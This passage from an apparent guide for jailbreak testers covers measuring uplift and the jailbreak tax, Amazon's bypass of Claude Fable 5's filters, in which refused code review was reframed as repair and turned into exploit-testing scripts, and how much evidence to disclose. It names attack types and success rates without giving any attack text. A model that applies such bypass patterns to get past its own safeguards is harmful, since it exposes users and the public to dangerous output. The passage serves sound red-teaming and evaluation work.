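Larger models did no better in that study, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 family. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with newer models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum length, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the request, and the stronger models were better at deciphering it. The result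 is fairly credible because the researchers work at Anthropic, which would have preferred to find that jailbreaks ruin the answers.

The measured loss may still understate the loss on real tasks. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best one, which a careless attacker wouldn't do. Picking the right option is also easier than writing a procedure that works. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable, but testers shouldn't assume a jailbroken answer is accurate.

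In cybersecurity, accuracy is relatively easy to check, because a specialist can run the code against a test copy of the software on an isolated machine. In chemistry and biology, testers should not follow a weapon recipe to check it, so they need experts in the particular subfield to review the answers. As with hand-labelling, two experts should mark the answers separately and blind. Testers can include a few answers with known errors to see whether the experts are reading closely enough to catch mistakes.

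A team without experts can still measure the jailbreak tax, which is the share of its accuracy that a model loses under attack. The team could ask the model 100 harmless technical questions from the same field, with and without the attack. If accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the tax would be 25%. This would measure how accurate the model generally is under attack, but the team still wouldn't know whether a particular dangerous answer is right.

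### Choosing the baseline

Counterfactual uplift is the difference that access to the model makes to someone's chance of success:

$$U = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{other tools and the model}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{other tools})$$

Uplift is how much a model helps people beyond what they could already get elsewhere. Measuring it properly takes two comparable groups attempting the same task, one with the model and one without. A quick tester can only compare answers. The tester puts the same request to the new model, a search engine, the developer's previous model, a rival's model and an open model, and an expert compares the results without knowing their source. Every model should get the same number of attempts, or the tester may report uplift that doesn't exist.

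The search for the answer's facts also needs real effort, such as an hour of a competent person's time. Even if that person finds every fact, the model may have saved a novice weeks of collecting and sorting them. The model can also answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong, which a web page can't.

How much a model's answer adds depends on which tools count as already available. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before. Anyone who compares a new model only with its predecessor will find almost no difference, yet ten generations add 20 points. A careful tester therefore compares the new model both with using no AI and with using the AI that people already have.

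Neither NeuralTrust nor Tenable reported comparing the Molotov cocktail recipe it obtained with what people could already find without the model. The recipe is so well known that the model's answer probably added almost nothing. Asking for it is a reasonable way to show that a safeguard failed, but it gives little evidence that the failure matters.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Judgments about uplift had unusually large consequences in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone with strong filters, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

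On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter placing both under export controls.

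According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. Willison's (2026) script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute and got its last reply just before 10 p.m. Eastern time.

Anthropic privately showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that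 tested the repairs.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says it didn't bypass anything, but Anthropic calls it a bypass and counts one of the outputs as code for exploiting a flaw. A script that tests a fix often works by triggering the flaw, so both may be describing the same output.

Moussouris's review is limited because Anthropic chose her and she had spent years arguing against broad export controls on security tools. But she had read the report, and she believed no other outside expert had. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of specialists called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, her colleagues hadn't yet read the report, so their letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is useful evidence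 about the other models they work with every day.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the additional classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching the wrong users.

### What Anthropic's replication settles

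While the models were offline, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Those that could find the same flaws included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model tested.

Quick tests usually lack this kind of baseline comparison, and it is strong evidence that Amazon's report didn't demonstrate any uplift. Anthropic hasn't said how many attempts each model needed, or whether it told the models where to look. Knowing which file contains a flaw makes it much easier to find. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the code.

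The replication also can't show that the bypass was harmless in general. If even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, the task was too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Fable 5 would have produced the same result whether the bypass had unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities or almost none. To measure how much it unlocked, a tester would collect flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, then check whether Fable 5 finds them with the bypass. A team with access to all three models could probably do this in a few days, but neither Anthropic's account nor Moussouris's mentions such a test.

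For the same reason, the replication provides little evidence about how capable Mythos 5 is. Tom's Hardware wrote that it supported the argument that the abilities of Mythos-class models "were oversold", but models of different ability can succeed at the same task, just as a chess grandmaster and a club player can both solve an easy puzzle.

### "Uniquely dangerous" and "trivial"

The government based its case on what the filters were blocking. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a bypass allowing people to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they fell below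 the level Mythos had set.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities. If so, the uplift could have been large. Neither the government nor the companies published evidence for this, and Moussouris's description of the report doesn't support it. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department's letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. S&P Global (2026) reported that a department official later told Congress that the controls had gone through no interagency review and that none was required.

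In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya challenged Anthropic, arguing that a company can't call its model uniquely dangerous and also say that a jailbreak of it adds nothing to what other public models offer. The firm wrote that both claims might contain some truth but couldn't both be the whole picture.

A model can have dangerous abilities even if a bypass reaches only its ordinary ones. This was essentially Anthropic's answer. It said the technique had got into the safety margin around the dangerous abilities, but not into the abilities themselves. However, Anthropic's evidence came from easy flaws, which couldn't show how far the bypass reached. The firm's objection is therefore logically flawed, but it does identify a real gap in the evidence.

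All the parties had something at stake. Anthropic's newest product was offline, and the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon's warning is more credible because it was a major investor in Anthropic, but Amazon also sells its own models. The administration was in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of AI. These interests are a good reason to want somebody else to make the comparison, though they don't show who was right.

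### A severity scale that starts with uplift

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published after Fable 5 returned, has an assessor first score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond what scanners, public exploit kits and other available models provide. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest of five levels. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, and the total determines the level, up to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is several times as serious as the one below.

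Accuracy counts toward the capability gain score. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, that score falls, because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. The prompting skill an attacker needs counts separately, under ease of weaponization.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, to show that a jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. In December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could find it, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak with the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

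If Anthropic's replication is right, Amazon's technique provides nothing new, so the finding would also score zero. Without the rule that a zero ends the scoring, it would still have got a high mark for discoverability, because almost anybody could have thought of the request.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticizes the scale, drawing on experience with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The scale doesn't consider what the jailbroken model can access, though the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. It also doesn't account for evidence that criminals are already using the technique. The companies drafting the scale would be rating failures of their own products, which the article compares to software vendors scoring their own flaws. These objections are sound, although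 the article's author helped found a rival scoring project.

The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it can't rate a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons or fraud. Its baseline also makes one company's severity score depend on its competitors' models. If a rival releases a capable model with hardly any safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model get lower severity scores. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but it hides any rise in total danger.

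Adding the scores has a drawback too. A narrow, secret technique that gives experts a large advantage can get the same total as a weaker one that scores a little on everything. Anthropic lets assessors raise the final level in such cases but never lower it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public measurement of uplift in biology required a trial too large and too long for anyone to run in launch week. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus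 from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. The researchers had expected a much larger effect when they planned the trial. So had the biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

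| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts matter for quick tests because they show that knowing the subject isn't enough to judge uplift. An expert can spot an error in an answer and still misjudge what a novice would do with that answer.

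AI may still have helped, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% probability would take about 320 people in each group. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. An analysis of all the tasks together, designed after the results were in, estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

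In the trial, non-experts using AI relied on fluent answers that often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. They submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without AI, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Other measurements give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong's participants had access to o3. A launch-week test that uses written questions can at most measure uplift on tasks like these, and that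 uplift evidently doesn't translate directly into success in the lab.

Smaller laboratory studies are a poor substitute for larger ones. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ChatGPT o1 that was too small to give a statistically significant result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory study by Anthropic with only eight participants.

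Even Hong's trial couldn't have isolated the effect of one new model, because the comparison group had no AI. Measuring that effect would require another group using earlier models, and the difference between the two AI groups would probably be smaller and harder to detect. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, so the researchers added it partway through. The results appeared six months after the last session. They apply to novices using the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved a great deal since then, and trained biologists might have gained more from the same models.

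### Does asking for proof excuse weak safeguards?

Nobody can measure uplift in people within weeks, so a developer could answer every jailbreak by saying that no one has proved any harm. This objection to uplift tests is partly right. Hong's trial found no significant effect but couldn't rule out a large one, so a lack of proven uplift doesn't show that there is none. A developer that waited for such a trial before repairing a filter would usually have replaced the model before the results came in.

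Testers can show that a safeguard failed without proving that the harmful answer adds to what people can already get. Working ransomware from Fable 5 would show that its filter had failed, however much ransomware is already available. The developer should fix the filter because the same weakness might let through something worse. There are exceptions. For example, Anthropic's July list says that Fable 5 should block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. For that category, testers need to try other models to tell whether the filter failed.

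Fixes also have drawbacks. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the classifier added after Amazon's report switches defenders to a weaker model while attackers keep using GPT-5.5 and Chinese models. If the blocked technique gives attackers nothing they can't get from those models, the new classifier barely hinders them.

The evidence required should therefore increase with the severity of the action. A transcript is enough to justify notifying the developer, and a plausible route to something worse is enough to justify repairing a filter. Withdrawing a model from all its users should require at least comparing its answer with what is available elsewhere, which takes days rather than months. In June, the government took the step of withdrawing a model without publishing such a comparison.

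A team testing a model in its launch week can't determine whether the model provides uplift, but it can report what it checked and found, for example: "The model answered the request. One chemist read the answer and found two errors that would make the procedure fail. Two older models gave similar answers when we asked them directly."

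## Publishing the prompts or holding them back

After grading and checking the answers, a tester has to decide how much of the evidence to publish. The evidence consists of the requests, any attack text added to get past the safeguards, and the model's answers. Requests are usually safe to publish, because a question about making nerve gas doesn't teach anyone to make it. A working attack text is riskier, since other people can use it with their own requests, and a harmful answer may contain dangerous instructions. But if the tester withholds everything, nobody else can tell whether the test was sound.

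### The case for each

Anyone who can copy and paste can use an attack prompt for as long as it works. Keeping the prompt private gives the developer time to fix the fault before many people know about it. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique full marks for discoverability if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating.

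The delay helps only if the developer uses it. Eighteen days after the US government's order of 12 June, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. But its newest models were offline at the time, and few reports put a developer under that much pressure.

Withholding the requests protects much less and can hide serious mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read Chu's list of 160 "harmful" requests to show that many were harmless or borderline. A hidden list also makes cherry-picking easy. Suppose a tester sends 200 requests, gets harmful answers to 30, and reports a success rate of 60% on "a set of 50 requests" that includes those 30. The rate over all 200 was 15%, but readers can't find that out.

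Some companies also make money from withheld findings. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page lists 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones, and offers paying customers hundreds of days of early access. Customers can use that time to protect their products, but the company has a financial reason to keep reports hidden for longer, and each customer who reads one could leak it. Its counts of working jailbreaks for three Claude models come from the same kind of private catalogue, and Hall presented them alongside a recommendation for the company's scanner. The counts may be accurate, but readers can't check them, and they also serve as advertising.

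### Screenshots and a confidential report

Both disputes over Fable 5 in June 2026 were hard to settle because so little of the evidence was public.

Pliny's post on X included screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, as well as what Pliny said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic disputed the screenshots and told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Only Anthropic could have done that review, because it holds the usage records. The system prompt adds little to Pliny's case, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop users from extracting them.

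Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified either side's account. It said such disputes tend to be "resolved more by institutional credibility than empirical consensus". The article is unsigned and thinly sourced, but this is a fair description of what happened, since readers could believe either a well-known hacker or the company whose product was under attack.

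Some of this was avoidable. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. After that, the records may be gone. Within the 30 days, a tester who had recorded the time and identifier of each request could ask the company to confirm which model wrote each answer. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but a wrong denial about a specific request would be riskier for it than a wrong general denial.

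In the second dispute, even the developer had trouble finding out what the evidence was. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had to work out for itself which finding it was answering.

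The public knew even less. While the models were offline, Hall, whose company specializes in jailbreaks, wrote that Pliny's viral jailbreak was the immediate cause of the order. According to Anthropic's later account, the cause was Amazon's confidential report. Readers without Hall's expertise had little chance of identifying the cause correctly.

Moussouris read the report and described it publicly. Willison (2026) relied on her description when he agreed with her that treating the behavior as a jailbreak was absurd. A reader can find that a report's conclusions don't follow from its evidence, but can't tell from the report alone whether the evidence is genuine or how often the technique works. Anthropic went further by repeating the tasks on other models, but it was judging a complaint about its own product.

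The most independent check was by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, which tested the safeguards from before and after the fix. But the public heard about it from Anthropic, which said CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That general verdict includes no success rate, so readers can't tell from it how well Amazon's technique had worked.

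Anthropic said the flaws described in the report were minor and already known. If so, publishing the code and the requests would have helped attackers very little, and it would have let outsiders repeat the test within days.

### Situations that change the balance

A developer can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so there is little point in waiting for a fix before publishing. But an attack prompt would also keep working on those copies indefinitely. People with the weights and some technical skill usually have other ways to remove a model's refusals, so a published prompt mainly helps people without that skill. Withholding the prompt weakens the evidence less than it would for a hosted model, because a saved copy never changes and a third party can repeat the test years later. The tester should still publish the result quickly, since businesses running the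 model may need to add their own filters.

If an attack text is already circulating, withholding it protects almost nobody, and testers should say exactly which version they used. But a technique made from public parts may not itself be public. In FAR.AI's test, most random combinations of known techniques failed, so publishing one that works would save an attacker much of the effort of finding it.

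The case for withholding the attack text is strongest when the same text works on many models. Publishing it exposes all of them at once, and their developers are unlikely to have fixes ready at the same time. If each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of fixing the fault within 90 days, the chance that all five do so is about 33%. Telling only one developer doesn't protect users of the other four models. The tester can still publish the attack's success rate on each model, which helps customers choose between them and puts pressure on the slowest developers.

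### What partial disclosure can prove

Testers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The main options in between provide different kinds of evidence:

| Option | What it can establish | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developer | The developer can reproduce the fault and fix it | Everything, unless the developer confirms it publicly |
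| Deposit with a third party that re-runs the test | The attack worked for somebody else, on a stated system and date | The third party's competence and independence |
| Cryptographic hash now, text later | The tester had this exact text by that date | That the text ever worked |
| Redacted transcripts | What kind of answer the tester says the model gave | That the transcript is genuine and the hidden parts are accurate |
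| Everything except the attack text | Whether the requests, settings and statistics were sound | The success rate under attack |
| Timed disclosure | Nothing at first, then whatever the tester releases | That the tester will keep to the date |

Redacted transcripts are weaker evidence than they look, because the dangerous details the tester removes are also the ones an expert would need to judge whether the answer is correct. The redacted text could be a working recipe or nonsense. A tester can partly solve this by showing the full answer to one outside expert in confidence and publishing the expert's name and verdict.

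Publishing everything except the attack text is usually the best choice for a small team. Readers can check whether the requests deserved a refusal, recalculate the confidence interval and see how many attempts the tester made. They can also send the same requests without the attack and compare the results with the tester's baseline. If the tester reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and other people get 20%, one of the tests is flawed. The drawback is that developers can then train on the requests.

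### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the file or find another file that matches it. To commit to a document $m$ without revealing it, the tester generates a long random string $r$ and publishes

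$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the tester joins the two pieces together. Later, the tester releases $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute $c$ to confirm that they match. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, somebody who suspected that the tester had used a particular well-known prompt could hash that prompt and compare the results.

A matching hash proves that the tester had the document by the date $c$ appeared, provided the tester couldn't alter the post or its date. This can settle an argument over who found a jailbreak first. But it doesn't show that the jailbreak worked, because a hash of gibberish looks just like a hash of a working attack.

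Publishing hashes of prompts before testing doesn't prevent cherry-picking. A tester could publish hashes of a hundred different prompts, then reveal only the one that worked. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes the tester published and what happened with the other prompts.

Hashes are more useful for committing to a test plan. Before a model's release, a tester could publish one hash of the request list, the number of attempts and the grading rules. If the tester published the plan itself after the test, readers could check it against the hash and confirm that the tester hadn't chosen the requests after seeing the answers.

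A tester can also hash each transcript separately and let an outsider choose some at random to inspect in confidence. Suppose 50 out of 500 transcripts are fake or badly graded. If the outsider inspects 30, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one bad transcript, and the tester can't replace it without changing its hash. The outsider still has to recognize the problem. Bad grading is visible in the transcript, but detecting a good forgery may require the developer's records.

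### Re-running the test

Having a third party repeat the test is the best way to support a claim about a secret attack. The third party should write its own requests, because an attack text may work only on the requests its inventor used to develop it. Even a small re-run can be informative. If a technique works on 80% of requests of a certain kind, it will succeed on at least 12 out of 20 new ones 99% of the time. If it works on only 30%, it will reach 12 about 0.5% of the time. These figures assume that the 20 requests aren't near-copies of each other and that the third party grades the answers by the same standard as the original test.

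If the developer of a hosted model blocks the attack before the third party tries it, a failed re-run doesn't show that the original claim was false. The tester should therefore deposit the attack on the day they notify the developer, or slightly earlier, and the third party should record the date, access route and settings.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a central clearinghouse to which developers and others would report evidence of dangerous AI capabilities. It would pass noteworthy reports to people who could defend against those capabilities. The proposal concerns capabilities rather than jailbreaks, and forwarding a report isn't the same as testing it. Still, a body that already receives such reports in confidence would be a natural place to re-run a jailbreak. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities,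 and Anthropic has said it will take part.

### Setting a deadline

In ordinary software security, researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish the details. This gives the company time to fix the flaw and pressures it to do so before the deadline.

A 90-day disclosure deadline works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A developer may block the exact text it received while slight variations still work. Publishing the original text on day 90 could then give attackers a good starting point.

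The tester can publish the result and the attack text at different times. The result should come out soon, because customers are deciding whether to use the model and the developer may replace it within months. The tester can give the developer a deadline for a fix, then repeat the test on that date and announce whether the attack still works. This puts pressure on the developer without releasing the text, which can stay private until it no longer works on any of the affected models.

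### Private reports and bounties

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and a co-author, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay bug bounties for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also opened a program in July for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

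A reporting route doesn't guarantee a fix. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, it has found that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. FAR.AI would benefit from stronger obligations on developers, but an unknown tester is unlikely to be treated better than FAR.AI is.

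Bounties can also distort the public record if their confidentiality terms cover the whole finding, because a tester who succeeds may then have to keep quiet about it. A developer with a generous bounty could look safer than a rival without one because people who break the rival's model are free to say so. The developer with the bounty could also announce the program's overall result while participants cannot add to it or dispute it. Fairer terms would keep the attack text and the harmful answers confidential but allow testers to publish the date, the type of request, the number of attempts and whether they succeeded.

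The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, prefers voluntary information-sharing for lower-risk incidents and early warning signs, arguing that overly broad reporting requirements could discourage companies from sharing them. That is a reasonable concern, especially for false alarms. But private sharing between companies doesn't help customers or outside researchers unless somebody eventually publishes the results.

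### Legal risk and account bans

Testers may hesitate to publish, or even to report privately, if doing so reveals that they broke a company's rules. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced it would no longer bring criminal charges for "good faith" security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reported. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing testers or closing their accounts. It is also unclear whether persuading a chatbot to give advice on fraud counts as security research.

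*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers to commit voluntarily to a legal safe harbor for good-faith research in the public interest and a technical one to protect researchers' accounts. Both would cover tests for any output that the company's usage policy prohibits, not only conventional security flaws. The paper also objected to companies having "sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, as they did under Meta's and Anthropic's terms at the time. A company with that power could withdraw protection from a tester whose findings embarrassed it.

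Account protection matters a great deal in launch week because a revoked API key, like the one Agarwal lost during the Kimi K3 audit, disrupts a test immediately. A lawsuit would probably take months to have any effect.

The legal safe harbor would require researchers to follow established practices for disclosing security flaws, which many quick testers don't do. Those practices usually involve telling the company first and giving it time to respond. A tester who posts a working attack on launch day therefore might not qualify for protection. Publishing the success rate and sending the attack text to the developer would give the tester a stronger claim.

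In January, HackerOne (2026) turned the idea into a standard framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It gives companies and researchers shared terms for authorizing tests, and CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behavior as well as security. HackerOne makes its money by connecting companies with testers, so it has a commercial interest in wide adoption. The framework protects testers only if the company whose model they are testing has adopted it.

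Even with legal protection, a tester may not know where to send a finding that affects ten companies. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) presents FLARE-AI as a partial answer. A tester fills in one report, and the system is designed to send it to every organization the flaw affects. Forty-nine experts from 32 organizations helped develop it, and the software is open source. But FLARE-AI is still a demonstration that delivers reports only to a few organizations that have agreed to receive them. A tester with a jailbreak that works on many models still has to contact most of the developers one at a time.

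## Which published findings survive these weaknesses

Nearly every quick outside test has some of the flaws described so far, but a small flaw cannot overturn a large result. A reader can often judge whether a conclusion holds without re-running the test, by assuming each flaw is as bad as it could plausibly be and checking whether the result still supports the claim.

### Reading a flawed test

The method has four steps:

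1. Restate the claim in one sentence. Name the system and say whether the claim is about existence, a rate or a comparison. For a rate or a comparison, decide which number would make the claim false.
2. List the flaws, then cross out any that push the result away from the claim. Leaked requests make a model look safer, so they can't undermine a claim that it is unsafe.
3. Give each remaining flaw its worst plausible size, using measurements from similar tests.
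4. Apply all of them together, in the direction that hurts the claim, and see what is left.

This standard is harsh because real errors partly cancel out, so a claim that survives it is fairly reliable, but one that fails may still be true. In a comparison of two models, the main threat is flaws that affect them differently. A grader that makes the same mistakes on both will shrink a real gap but won't create one.

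Some of these flaws can change an attack's measured success rate by tens of percentage points. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. For an attack based on translation, a text search for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model with a detailed rubric counted four (2.7%). For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Another attack led a rival by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after the researchers limited both to five answers per request. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an attack on Claude 2 that succeeded 24% of the time with one programming language and 74% with another.

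These are extreme cases on small or old models, so a reader has to choose allowances for error that fit the test. A 93-point allowance for grading errors would be far too large if people read every answer, but the allowance should be generous if the tester doesn't identify the grader.

### A perfect score and a small gap

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 requests out of 50, and the claim is that it works on most requests of that kind. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate starts at about 93%. Now assume that the grader wrongly flags 20% of harmless answers and misses no harmful ones, which is the least favorable assumption for the claim. The usual grader correction gives

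$$\alpha = \frac{0.93 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} \approx 0.91$$

The lower limit has fallen by only two points. The grader would have to flag 86% of harmless answers to bring it down to 50%. Doubtful requests don't change the result much either. If 15 of the 50 requests deserved an answer, the attack still succeeded on all of the other 35, and the lower limit for those is 90%.

Using a text search for refusal phrases could still invalidate the result. In Nguyen's translation test, if the language model's verdicts were right, the text search counted at least 140 of 146 failures as successes.

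Small gaps are much less reliable. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 8% of 1,000 requests and model B to 5% of another 1,000. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But both models could have a true failure rate of 2%. If the grader catches all of those failures but also flags 6.1% of A's harmless answers and 3.1% of B's, the measured rates will be 8% and 5%. The three-point difference in false positives explains the whole gap, so testing another 10,000 requests wouldn't remove it.

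### Sorting five well-known claims

In this table, a claim "falls" if the published evidence doesn't support it, even if it might be true:

| Claim | Result | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Testers bypassed GPT-5's safeguards within a day | Stands | GPT-5 gave harmful instructions at least once |
| GPT-4o was more robust than GPT-5 | Falls | A weak hint in that direction, for the versions available through the API |
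| Attacks on DeepSeek's models nearly always succeed | Stands | Near-total failure under attack, in three models released over more than a year |
| The Fable 5 bypass opened restricted capabilities | Stands in a narrower form | One borderline output, with no sign of abilities that other models lack |
| Claude models resisted more and more jailbreaks | Stands in a narrower form | Fewer of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on each newer model |

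### The GPT-5 bypasses

NeuralTrust and Tenable each published a single success, which is enough for an existence proof. Either finding could still be wrong if the transcript was forged or the testers were mistaken about which model answered. Even if each post had a 20% chance of being wrong in one of these ways, and the errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 4%.

NeuralTrust also concluded that the test exposed "a critical flaw in safety systems that screen prompts in isolation", according to SecurityWeek. One success can't show why an attack worked, so the test doesn't support this explanation.

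Before GPT-5 launched, invited testers at FAR.AI had already found a more serious weakness. FAR.AI wrote in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had fully bypassed all of the model's real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI had mitigated the weakness before release. According to OpenAI's system card, FAR.AI found no complete bypass that preserved output quality. Both accounts can be true if the bypass made the answers worse.

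In a later test, a jailbreak's success rate depended heavily on which GPT-5 model answered. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes the outlet's attempts to use the jailbreak on several OpenAI models. GPT-5 refused all 20 times, but the jailbreak worked 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 93% of the time on the older o4-mini. It also worked in 243 of 250 attempts on two open models. At the time, ChatGPT switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so someone who had chosen GPT-5 could end up with a model much more vulnerable to the jailbreak. GPT-5's 20 refusals are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

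NBC's percentages measure how often models complied, not whether their answers were usable. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher who reviewed ten answers about biological weapons from an open model, found that many individual steps looked correct but the instructions as a whole would probably not work.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

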